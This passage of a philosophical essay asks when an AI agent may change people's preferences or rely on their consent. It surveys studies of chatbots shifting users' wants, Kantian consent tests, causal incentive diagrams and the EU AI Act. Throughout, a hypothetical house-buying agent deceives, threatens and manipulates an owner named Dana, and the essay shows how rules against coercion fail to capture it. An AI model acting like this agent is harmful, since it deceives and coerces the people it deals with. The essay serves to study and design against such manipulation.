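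A developer could prevent some kinds of influence, but not all, by making the agent too short-sighted to plan ways of changing people. Clickbait gets clicks immediately, so a short-sighted system would still have reason to use it. Only a system that looks further ahead would take into account that users stop trusting it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be much use.

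Their most careful proposal lets the agent act only if the result scores at least as high as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might come to have. This protects Dana, because under her present preferences the two plans that end in a sale score 14 and 8, while leaving her alone scores 20. But the rule would also stop a teacher whose pupil would currently rather be playing football. It would block almost any important change in a person's values, because some version of that person would reject the change.

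### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats the problem as one of fair representation among the selves that make up a life. He argues that a person making a decision also makes it on behalf of their past and future selves, and should therefore take a weighted average of how much each self values the whole life. He applies this idea to outside influence in *Nudging for changing selves* (2022).

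You can partly choose how much weight to give each of your selves. Pettigrew thinks you must normally give every self some weight, though you may ignore one whose values you find morally abhorrent. A past self who made sacrifices for you may have a claim to more weight, and you may give less to a future self you hardly recognise.

Pettigrew's main example is someone deciding whether to adopt a child. She now values a child-free life at 12 and a parent's life at 8, but if she adopts, she will value being a parent at 128. If she gives her present self three times the weight of her future self, adopting scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for staying child-free. So she has reason to adopt, although she would currently rather not. Pettigrew thinks a government may nudge her towards adopting if the nudge has the higher weighted score both before and after it happens.

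With the same weights, selling at once scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 24 = 12 for Dana, and changing her first scores 14.75. Both are well below the 20 she gets if the agent leaves her alone. Selling at once would score higher than leaving her alone only if she gave her future self more than three quarters of the weight.

This seems a fair way for Dana to think about her own future, but it works less well as a limit on an agent that can decide how enthusiastic her future self will be. If the agent could make the changed Dana value a year of renting at more than 28, instead of 12, selling at once would beat leaving her alone even with her present self weighted three to one. She could guard against this by giving such a fanatical self very little weight. But most people have never set these weights, and Pettigrew says the nudger then needs strong evidence of how they would set them. An agent with a good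 response model might claim to have that evidence, though it would hardly be neutral.

### What long use of AI changes

Experimenters have recently begun to follow people through weeks of talking to AI systems. Most measured feelings and habits, but a few also asked people what they wanted. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. They mainly measured loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but every group used the chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. People who used it for longer each day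 were lonelier and more dependent, but they chose how long to use it, so the loneliness may have come first.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) also asked the same participants, before and after, whether they would choose an AI or a human to talk to about personal issues. (They could choose both.) Overall, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The change depended on what people had talked about.

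| Assigned topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, this is good evidence that the personal conversations changed what people wanted, or at least what they said they wanted. The researchers did not check whom the participants actually turned to afterwards.

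Some of the change may be unobjectionable because it is ordinary learning, as when someone finds she likes a restaurant she had expected to dislike. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues had people discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. People who had originally wanted a human thought more highly of the AI's emotional support after the conversation.

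Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found a pattern that is harder to explain as learning. They adjusted the inner workings of a language model to make versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, and had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Yet people who had used the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended, and their wish for future AI companionship was about 6 points higher. A month of use produced no discernible benefit to their emotional or social health.

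About 23% of the participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that giving 23 people a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one adds one person to this group. If Dana wanted something more and more while enjoying it less and less, she would have a complaint that didn't depend on her old preferences. An agent could avoid giving her that complaint by making sure she enjoys her new life.

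*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) also measured whom people wanted to turn to. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with an AI or used no AI for the study. The AI agreed with them, was neutral or challenged them. People with the agreeable AI became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than with the neutral AI, on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI, and 54.6% said they would most like to keep using the agreeable one.

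Evidence from ordinary use is broader, but it doesn't track people over time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a user might form false beliefs, hand over value judgements or act against her own values. Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and were more common in discussions of relationships and lifestyle. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe signs higher approval than average, so training a model on immediate approval might encourage such conversations. Because the study looked at single transcripts, it can show that someone asked an AI what to value, but not whether her values had changed a month later.

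Studies lasting a year are rarer and show less about causes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being through reduced contact with people, but users had not been assigned to it, so it may not have caused the difference. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed up with participants in a five-week experiment to find what predicted problematic use a year later. The experiment had increased their attachment to an AI without a measurable rise in dependency. Closeness seems to grow even when nothing special is done to create it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people felt closer to a chatbot over successive sessions in every condition, and volunteered more information about themselves.

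These researchers measured only preferences about AI itself, such as whether to confide in it. The changes were modest, and in most cases nobody intended them. No study has tested whether two years of influence from an AI could change how somebody wants to live.

### Tests of legitimate change

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges, proposed that a nudge is acceptable if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". In practice, this means asking the person afterwards, under ideal conditions for reflection. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, gives a counterexample. A man is firmly opposed to adopting a child, and his government pushes him into it with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. He comes to love the child so much that he is glad when he learns what the government did. For the same reason, Dana's gratitude for the weekly pieces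 is weak evidence that influencing her with them was acceptable.

We might require that a person approve of the influence both before and after it changes her values. Pettigrew gives a counterexample in which someone values becoming a parent at 128 and staying child-free at 120. If she adopts, her values will change so that she values being a parent at 12 and being child-free at 8. She favours adoption both before and after, yet she would have been much better off without it, with a life she valued at 120 instead of 12. The requirement can also be too strict. Charlie may reject a therapist's help today and be right to value it in a year. And if someone's earlier preferences had already adapted to a deprived life, giving those preferences a veto would help keep that person deprived.

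Perhaps it matters whether the person knows how the change will happen. A woman who joins the police knowing that the job will make her more conformist has some control over that change. If the agent had told Dana at the start, "these pieces tend to make people want to sell", she could have cancelled them. But a regular gambler may know that once he sits down at the poker table he will become willing to lose far more than he planned, and knowing this doesn't prevent it. People also change for the better in ways they couldn't have foreseen, for instance after surviving a serious illness or reading a great novel.

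Keeping the alternatives open is another possible safeguard. Suppose the agent promises that Dana may buy her flat back at the same price for five years. This would protect her well if she had sold in a moment of weakness, but it would do little if she had changed and no longer wanted the flat. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, participants saw their friends as often as before but enjoyed their company less.

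The agent could instead stop sending the pieces for six months and see whether Dana returns to her old preference. If she does, her new preference depended on constant pressure, which is a good reason not to let her sell yet. If she doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because thorough indoctrination is as lasting as sound education. Parents wouldn't return to their old preferences either, since they remain attached to their children however they came to have them.

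Pettigrew suggests looking at who does the influencing. Families, friends and newspapers all help shape everyone's ends. He objects when the influence comes from a government, or anyone else with great power over the person's life, and compares the case to party propaganda in schools. His objection applies to an agent that talks to Dana every week and has a model of how she will respond, but it doesn't work for parents. A father who brings up his daughter to love music has more power over her than most governments have over an adult, and few people would object, at least if she grows up able to give music up.

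## Could the person have consented to being treated this way?

We could ask whether Dana could have agreed at the time to what the agent was doing, instead of whether she is grateful afterwards. The idea comes from Immanuel Kant, who forbids treating people merely as means in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). His example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he won't. Kant says that the lender "cannot possibly agree to my way of behaving toward him" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*).

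Kant doesn't explain why this is impossible. Some lenders would happily have given the money away.

### The lender who knows

Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, argues that a lender deceived by a false promise to repay has no chance to agree to the deception, because he doesn't know the promise is false. If he knew and still handed over the money because he wanted the borrower to have it, the transaction would be a different one. He would be giving a handout if he said he knew, or only pretending to accept the promise if he kept quiet.

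Korsgaard concludes that a person can assent to an act only if she knows what is going on and has some power over it. An act therefore treats someone merely as a means if it depends on her ignorance, as a lie does, or on her powerlessness, as a mugging does. This is true even if the victim wouldn't have minded. A thief who takes a book that its owner was about to give him still steals it, even if he could predict the gift perfectly.

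Her description of the false promiser also fits Dana's agent. She writes that when someone makes you a false promise, "Your reason is worked, like a machine." The promiser works out that the lender will pay if he hears a promise, so he makes one.

As Kahn explains in *Defending the possible consent interpretation from actual attacks* (2014), Onora O'Neill's article "Between Consenting Adults" (1985) argues that people can genuinely consent only if they could also dissent, and if their dissent could stop or change what the other person does. If the other person presses on after hearing "no", a later "yes" is not genuine consent.

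This counts against the agent's whole campaign, whatever any one letter contains. Dana can turn down every letter, but she can't stop the campaign by refusing. If she writes back that she won't sell and wants no more letters, the agent treats her reply as a disturbance to correct for, like the phone call from her sister.

### Joggers, hikers and passers-by

Samuel Kerstein argued against the possible-consent test with the case of an unconscious jogger, who can't consent to resuscitation even though a passer-by who resuscitates him does nothing wrong. If an act were wrong only when the person doing it made consent impossible, the test wouldn't count the passer-by's act as wrong. But it also wouldn't count it as wrong for a man to assault a victim whom someone else had drugged, and that man clearly uses the victim even if he had no part in the drugging.

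Kerstein also describes some lost young men who secretly follow an experienced hiker down a mountain because they are too embarrassed to ask for help. They give him no chance to decide whether to guide them, but few people would call this a serious wrong.

Korsgaard accepts that her test forbids every lie. She treats the test as an ideal for people who deal honestly with each other, and thinks we need special principles for dealing with evil. You may lie to a murderer who asks where your friend is, because he is hiding his purpose and trying to use your honesty as a tool. By the same reasoning, Dana could mislead an agent that was deceiving her. But this exception doesn't cover a surprise party, where the hosts lie to the guest and nobody is evil.

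O'Neill can answer the party example because she applies her test only to the fundamental principle behind an act. The hosts act on a principle of friendship, which the guest could accept. Her view is more flexible as a result, but it also makes it easier to describe an act's principle too favorably. Dana's agent could say its fundamental principle is to help owners move house, but it would try to get Dana's flat even if moving were bad for her.

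Japa Pallikkathayil raises another objection. Suppose you look out of your window to see whether people are wearing coats, and someone in the street signals you to stop. Surely you may go on looking, yet the test seems to forbid it. Kahn replies that the test would at most require you to stop looking at that person. This seems reasonable, but it assumes that she has a say over who looks at her and no say over who looks at the street, and we can't derive that from the idea of possible consent.

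*The Possibility of Choice* (Pallikkathayil, 2011) argues that coercion is a problem because it interferes with a person's authority to choose. Dana has the authority to decide who gets her flat, and someone who gets her signature by threatening her doesn't leave that decision to her. She has no authority over whether a newspaper reports falling prices, so the editor doesn't need her consent, however strongly the report affects her.

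In *Never Merely as a Means*, Fahmy (2022) argues that a lack of consent makes an act wrong only if we owe the person a duty that her consent could release us from. A police officer, for example, owes a suspect no duty to get his consent before arresting him. Some other duties remain even if the person consents, such as the duty not to treat her with contempt. This view handles the jogger and arrest cases well, but it requires a prior account of what people owe one another, as Wertheimer's moralised baseline did.

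Fahmy also discusses Pauline Kleingeld's proposal that we use someone merely as a means unless, as a matter of principle, we would use her only with her actual consent. Fahmy thinks the jogger is a problem for this proposal too. Still, the proposal identifies something important about Dana's agent, which asks for her signature only because the law requires it and wouldn't ask if it could get the flat without one.

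### What someone could rationally agree to

Kant also says that the lender cannot share the borrower's end, and Kerstein built a test on that remark. Roughly, you can't share someone's immediate aim if achieving it would defeat an aim of your own that you would refuse to give up, even if you knew everything that would follow from his success. A patient who wants to see his daughter's wedding can't share a surgeon's aim of removing his heart for transplant. But the guest's sister-in-law, whom the hosts also deceive, can share their aim of keeping the party secret. The test gives the wrong answer in a tennis final. Neither finalist can share the other's aim of winning, so the test seems to imply that each uses the other merely as a means, even if both play fairly.

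Parfit (2002), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, interprets "cannot possibly agree" the way people use it about an outrageous proposal, to mean that they have decisive reasons to refuse. On his reading, it is wrong to treat people in ways they couldn't rationally consent to if they knew the relevant facts.

In Derek Parfit's main example, an earthquake traps you and a stranger, and rescuers can save either your leg or her life. You could rationally agree to lose the leg, because her life matters too, but she couldn't rationally agree to die for your leg. So the rescuers should save her, even if you object. A principle that gave everyone a veto would leave the rescuers with no permissible choice.

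Parfit also defends some lies. Suppose you ask me whether Grey is a murderer. He is, but if you knew, you couldn't hide it from him and he would kill you. You can't knowingly consent to my lie, because then it wouldn't deceive you. Parfit calls this a merely technical problem, because you would agree to the lie if you could then forget the conversation.

Dana's agent might use this principle to argue that, because the reasons for selling and keeping are evenly balanced, she could rationally agree to sell, so how the agent gets her to do it may not matter. Parfit's answer to this kind of argument is that a rapist can't defend himself by saying that his victim could rationally have agreed to sex, because she couldn't rationally have agreed to it happening without her consent. Parfit therefore asks whether the person could rationally have given consent in advance that she couldn't later withdraw.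 Before anaesthetics, for example, patients could rationally tell a surgeon to keep operating no matter what they said during the operation. Dana seems to have no reason to agree in advance that a buyer may lie to her or threaten her.

### Consent in a deterministic world

None of these tests requires choices to be uncaused. Suppose the state of the universe before the lender's birth determined his decision. He would still have refused if he had known the promise was false, and the borrower still relied on him not knowing. Being able to predict a choice doesn't change this either. An honest borrower may be certain that his sister will lend him the money, but he still tells her the truth and lets her decide.

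Korsgaard says that a person is a "first cause", and that a deceiver treats the person deceived as a mere link in a chain. If determinism is true, everyone is literally a link in a chain. But her two conditions for consent, knowledge and power, don't require anyone to be a first cause. Even an incompatibilist who insists that no one's consent is ultimately free in a deterministic world would still find it useful to distinguish a lender who knows the terms from one who doesn't, for example when deciding which loans a court should enforce.

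### If Dana knew how it worked

We can apply Korsgaard's two conditions to everything the agent might do to Dana. First we suppose she knew exactly how each act was meant to work, including what the agent had left out. Then we suppose she could also stop whatever the agent was doing or planning, without having to sell. The table gives her chance of selling in each case, again with invented figures.

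| What the agent does | As things are | If she knew how it worked | If she could also stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Gives her full price data | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Gives her selected data when she is tired | 70% | 25% | 20% |
| Gives her a false report | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Threatens to publish her messages | 95% | 95% | 20% |
| Gives her a sound argument | 99% | 97% | 97% |

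As on Strudler's test, once Dana knows about them, the false report no longer works and the selected data loses most of its effect. The selected data still has a little effect because she is tired, unless she can make the agent wait until morning. The full data keeps its effect because she can see for herself what it shows.

The figures for the sound argument are based on the assumptions that her building really is subsiding and that learning the agent's motive makes her only slightly less likely to sell. If the reasons for and against selling were evenly balanced, learning what the agent had left out would lower her chance of selling to about 50%.

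Knowledge alone doesn't weaken the threat, because a threat works only if the victim understands it. If the agent were bluffing, knowing that would be enough to defeat the threat. Definitions of manipulation as hidden influence use only the first condition, knowledge, so they don't cover open pressure. The second condition, the power to stop the treatment, covers the threat but is hard to apply. Suppose a shopkeeper plans to keep his bread unless Dana pays for it. If she could stop him from keeping it, she would take the bread and keep her money, so his ordinary offer would fail the test along with the agent's threat. We have to limit the test to things she has a right to stop, which requires an account of her rights or authority.

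### Surprises and placebos

Some welcome influences also fail the test. A surprise party doesn't surprise a guest who knows about it. A doctor who gives a patient sugar pills and calls them medicine may also be relying on the patient's ignorance. But in 2010 Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues openly gave placebos to people with irritable bowel syndrome, and 59% reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of those who got no pills. Because the pills helped these patients without the usual lie, only the lie would fail the test.

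It often helps to ask people about a practice in general instead of a particular instance of it. Volunteers in a drug trial agree beforehand that nobody will tell them whether they are getting the drug or a placebo. Friends planning a surprise party can find out whether someone likes surprises without mentioning the party. *Respectful Lying* (2016) goes further and argues, against Korsgaard and O'Neill, that lying to an innocent and competent person can sometimes respect her autonomy.

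An agent could also exploit consent to a practice. It could put a line about "personalised communications" on page 40 of a contract and later say that Dana had agreed to letters timed for when she was tired. The trial volunteers are in a better position because they know what the researchers will hide from them and can leave the trial. For her consent to count, Dana would need to know as much about the letters and be able to stop them.

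### Knowing that someone would say yes

An agent that predicts people's responses well might decide that it doesn't need to ask for their consent. Suppose it is 97% sure that Dana would let a photographer into her flat, so it sends him in while she is at work. He takes his pictures and breaks nothing. If the agent did this to a hundred such owners, about three would have refused if asked. Those three clearly have a complaint, but the 97 who would have agreed seem to have one too.

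They have a complaint because consent is something a person does. Fahmy describes it as a normative power, an ability to create a permission, often by speaking. A forecast is only evidence that Dana would use that power. Jill's scientists knew exactly how she would vote, but that didn't entitle them to fill in her ballot. If the photographer had asked, Dana could have told him to stay out of the bedroom, or changed her mind when she saw his muddy boots.

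*Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* adds that in friendships and sexual relationships, it matters that the other person recognises our consent and acts on it. Someone who acts on a forecast relies on his model of us instead of on our consent.

*Coercion and Consent* (2014) offers a rival view, proposing that we understand consent as our inferences about whether people agree, which can vary by degree with their options, information and competence. This may be useful for judging policies that affect millions of people, since no government can ask everyone about everything. But applied to Dana's consent, it would let the agent's confidence replace her answer, and the agent would need to talk to her less as its model improved.

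The forecast also depends on how somebody asks. In the response model, Dana's chance of agreeing to sell ranges from 20% to 99%, depending on what the agent does first. If the agent picks the 99% approach and then says that she would have consented anyway, it is citing an answer that it produced by choosing that approach.

According to a reader's summary of O'Neill's article, also called *Between Consenting Adults* (2006), she had a related worry that appeals to what a fully rational person would accept could lead to coercing people in the name of their more rational selves. An agent could make such an appeal look scientific by giving a percentage for what a fully rational Dana would say.

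### Patients who cannot answer

The case for predicting a patient's wishes is strongest when she is unconscious and somebody else has to decide about her treatment. Doctors commonly ask her relatives what she would have wanted, but a 2006 review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler found that people deciding for patients predicted the patients' wishes correctly 68% of the time. In 2014, Annette Rid and Wendler proposed that a "patient preference predictor" could help by using survey data to estimate what similar patients want.

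Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a more personal version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They would train a language model on material specific to the patient, such as her own writing, to predict which treatment she would choose.

Nathaniel Sharadin objected to the survey version in 2018 because it relies on "naked statistical evidence". Most people of a patient's age and sex might refuse a ventilator, but that isn't a reason she had for refusing one. Training a model on her own words partly answers this objection, since the model might reflect what she cared about. It could still be wrong about what she would want in an illness she had never imagined having. Like Jia and Sharma's digital personas, such a model might also make poor predictions for unusual people, whose wishes doctors would also find hard to guess.

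She might also prefer her daughter to decide, even if the model would be right more often. A predictor could try to forecast that preference too, but the daughter might reasonably object to relying on a machine's prediction that her mother would have preferred the machine to decide.

Even a perfect predictor wouldn't produce consent. It would help doctors respect an unconscious patient's values, which is a good reason to use it. If she wakes up and can decide, they should ask her, and if she refuses the treatment, it doesn't matter that the model gave a 97% chance that she would accept. Dana is already awake, and the agent avoids asking her openly only because she might say no.

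People who are still well could also sign a form telling doctors to follow such a model, or to ignore it. That would be consent in the ordinary sense if they understood what the model did and could change their minds.

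## Can a rule against coercion be written for an agent that models people as mechanisms?

A developer might give Dana's agent the rule "do not coerce or manipulate anyone." People can follow that rule because they already have the concepts of threat, choice and consent. The agent's model of the world may contain only the states Dana can be in, the acts open to the agent, and the probability that each act moves her from one state to another. To obey the rule, the agent would have to work out which of those transitions count as coercion.

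### Translating a rule into another model

De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) studies a general form of this problem. Suppose programmers tell a machine to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine later adopts quantum theory, in which atoms are not sharply distinct objects, it is no longer clear what its goal refers to. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an "ontology" is the set of things that a model treats as existing.

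De Blanc's remedy is a translation, φ, which maps each state in the new model to a state in the old one, or to a probability distribution over old states. If *U* scores the old states, the machine scores a new state *s* by the average value of *U*(φ(*s*)). The best translation lets each model reproduce the other's predictions most accurately.

De Blanc tested this kind of translation on a machine whose model of the world is a corridor of four cells. The machine can move left or right, and can detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Its model is then replaced with one in which the corridor has five cells. The best translation matched the ends with the ends, so the goal carried over, but it split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old middle cells. If the machine's rule had been "keep out of the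 second cell", the new middle cell would have been about half forbidden. The search also settled on different translations from different starting points, and de Blanc kept the best of ten runs.

"Do not coerce" is more like the rule about the second cell than the goal of reaching the end. The table lists three attempted translations that Dana's agent could apply using only its forecasts and a score for how much she likes each outcome.

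| What the agent does | Forbid leaving her under a 10% chance of keeping the flat | Forbid making refusal worse for her | Forbid removing any outcome she could have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens to publish her messages | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Threatens a braver owner, who sells only 60% of the time | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Gives her a sound argument | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
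| Turns away a buyer whose bid she would never have accepted | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

All three translations forbid the standard threat, so a developer who tests the agent only on standard threats can't tell which translation it has adopted.

Better predictions won't necessarily settle which translation to choose. De Blanc requires a translation to depend on how states behave and not on their labels. A translation based only on behaviour could swap the customers of Garnett's two pharmacists and fit the behaviour just as well, although only one of the customers has a right to free medicine.

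A wider model would help, because the customers' situations differ in what happens later, when one of them could get her money back in court. An agent that also modelled courts, complaints and conversations could learn how people use the word "coercion". *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that values are too complex, and too often implicit, for anyone to write down as a mathematical function, and compares how organisms acquired them with how language models learn them from text and human feedback. Learning the word from its use seems more promising than defining it. But an agent that can predict what Dana will call coercion may use that knowledge to stop her from complaining. De Blanc similarly worries that a machine whose goals refer only to its own inputs may tamper with whatever produces them.

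### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

One could look for parts of the concept that are easier to measure than the whole. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four such parts in existing definitions of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. Developers can look for incentives before a system does anything wrong. But a system may never learn to do what the incentive favours, and it may manipulate without any incentive, by imitating manipulative people in its training data. Incentives don't distinguish Dana's messages either, because the agent profits from whichever one makes her sell.

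For Carroll and colleagues, a system has intent only if it acts as if it were planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They describe a definition by Henry Ashton, on which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its act will cause the result, and benefits from the result. Dana's agent meets these conditions for the sale whether it sends the selected data or the sound argument. To distinguish the two cases, we have to ask whether the agent also intends her to misjudge the market. That means finding "misjudges the market" in the agent's model, and Carroll and colleagues warn that it could be impossible to translate reliably between a system's concepts and ours.

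Covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her, does separate the two messages, as the disclosure test did. But it is hard to measure, because asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues also suggest that someone who is aware of an influence is being persuaded if she assents to it and coerced if she doesn't. That makes coercion too broad, because Tonya may know exactly what Irving is doing when he makes her feel guilty, and resent it, without being coerced.

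Measuring harm requires a baseline, which is how the person would have fared otherwise, and a view about what is good for her. But if a definition of manipulation left out harm and counted all intentional influence, it would include a program that chose the order of maths exercises to help pupils learn.

### Stopping the agent from profiting

A developer can change an agent's incentives without fully defining manipulation. The developer draws a diagram of what causes what, then removes the agent's reward for the worrying parts. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to read an agent's possible incentives from such a diagram.

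In a diagram of Dana's case, a square stands for the agent's choice of message. Arrows run from the square to a circle for what Dana believes, from that circle to one for whether she sells, and from there to a diamond for the agent's payoff. Another arrow runs to the selling circle from a circle for how tired she is. A dotted line connects the tiredness circle to the square, because the agent can see how tired she is before it chooses.

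An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its choice, through that thing, to its payoff. Dana's beliefs lie on such a path, but her tiredness doesn't, because the message doesn't cause it. The agent has a reason to observe her tiredness but none to control it, so a rule against controlling her state of mind wouldn't cover the timing of the 70% message.

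*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to train agents that gain nothing by acting through certain causal paths. The designer marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify what we want for it and easy to damage it by deliberately influencing it. An ordinary agent picks the act *a* with the highest expected value of *U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)), where *Z*(*a*) is the state of the delicate part after the act. The new agent instead maximises the expected value of *U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*)), where *ā* is a default act that the designer chooses. It scores each act as though the delicate part had turned out as it would have under the default.

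In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the person's position is delicate, the agent scores the short way as though the person were still standing there, so it goes the long way. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. Dana's agent would likewise take advantage of her being tired.

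The next table applies the method to Dana, with sending nothing as the default. It gives the chance of a sale that the agent would use to score each act. The last column assumes that the designer marks only Dana's mistakes about the market as delicate, and that Dana would have made none if the agent had left her alone.

| What the agent does | Ordinary agent | All her beliefs are delicate | Only her mistakes are delicate |
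|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Gives her full price data | 35% | 20% | 35% |
| Gives her selected data when she is tired | 70% | 20% | 25% |
| Gives her a false report | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Threatens to publish her messages | 95% | 20% | 95% |
| Gives her a sound argument | 99% | 20% | 99% |

If all Dana's beliefs are delicate, the agent gains nothing from lying to her or threatening her, but it also gains nothing from honest persuasion. It wouldn't tell her its price if a letter cost a pound to send. If letters were free, it would have no reason to prefer the truth to a lie, because the method removes the reward for influencing her beliefs without prohibiting lies or threats.

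Marking only Dana's mistakes as delicate gives a much better result, but the designer must then define what counts as a mistake. This rule also misses the threat, since Dana is right to believe it. The designer could also mark what happens to her if she refuses as delicate, with a default in which the agent does nothing to her. If the default were instead the agent's usual practice, and the agent usually exposed owners who refused, the exposure would count as normal. By the same reasoning, Nozick's slave owner could count a beating as normal because everyone expects it. Farquhar and colleagues think the most principled default is what a trustworthy policy would do, but a designer can't learn from a forecast which policies deserve trust.

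The method also doesn't eliminate side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on simulated users who become more interested in whatever a recommender shows them. It slowed but did not stop the drift in their preferences, without noticeably reducing the recommender's accuracy. Even random recommendations changed those preferences somewhat. The method protects people only if unintended influence is mostly harmless. The designer also needs a good causal model, because experiments alone generally can't reveal these effects over several steps.

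A designer could avoid referring to Dana's beliefs by having the agent preserve her power, but measuring power by the number of different outcomes she can bring about would miss both the threat and the selected data. Before the threat, she could sell or keep the flat, and her messages would stay private either way. After it, she can sell the flat and have her messages stay private, or keep it and have them published. That is still two outcomes, so the measure would detect the threat only if it also took account of how bad each outcome was for her. The selected data doesn't reduce the number either, because it removes none of her options.

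### The European Union's ban

Legislators can leave part of the definition to courts. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative practices since 2 February 2025, with penalties in effect since that August, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

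The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation applies to techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. It can therefore cover a chatbot that learned to manipulate people even if nobody intended it to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* confirms that the ban does not require intent to manipulate.

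The Commission's non-binding guidelines contrast manipulation with "lawful persuasion". DLA Piper (2025) summarises lawful persuasion as presenting arguments or information in a way that appeals to reason and emotions, while explaining the AI system's objectives and functioning. The guidelines don't treat personalised advertising as manipulative in itself. The ban therefore combines several philosophical accounts. It treats manipulation as hidden influence or trickery, requires harm, and uses something like a disclosure test to distinguish manipulation from persuasion.

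The selected data probably impairs Dana's ability to make an informed decision, because it makes her 98% sure of something she has no evidence for. Whether Article 5 forbids the message depends on the harm. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that significant harm can be financial, and that its severity and reversibility matter. The message may well be illegal if Dana sells a £300,000 flat for £240,000, but it is probably lawful if she gets a fair price, even though the agent misled her in the same way.

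The sound argument also leads Dana to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, but it improves her understanding of her situation. It should count as lawful persuasion if the agent tells her that it wants the flat, and telling her would hardly reduce its chance of success. The article doesn't fit the threat well, because the threat works openly and needn't deceive her, so Dana would have to rely on laws against blackmail.

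Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, argued that the draft ban, which already covered distorted behaviour, should cover preferences too, because a system could change what people want long before they act on it. An agent that spent two years making Dana want to rent would be hard to catch by looking for one distorted decision. Franklin and colleagues also proposed defining an informed decision partly by the absence of manipulation. That would make the law circular, because the law identifies manipulation partly by its effect on informed decisions.

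### Rules that developers write for their models

Anthropic takes a different approach in *Claude's Constitution*, the document it published in January 2026 and uses to shape its Claude models. Askell and Carlsmith describe manipulation as influencing people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". They want Claude to rely on evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments and relevant, accurate appeals to emotion or self-interest, and never to exploit psychological weaknesses. They add that it is a warning sign if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling a person how it is influencing her, or expects her to be upset to find out.

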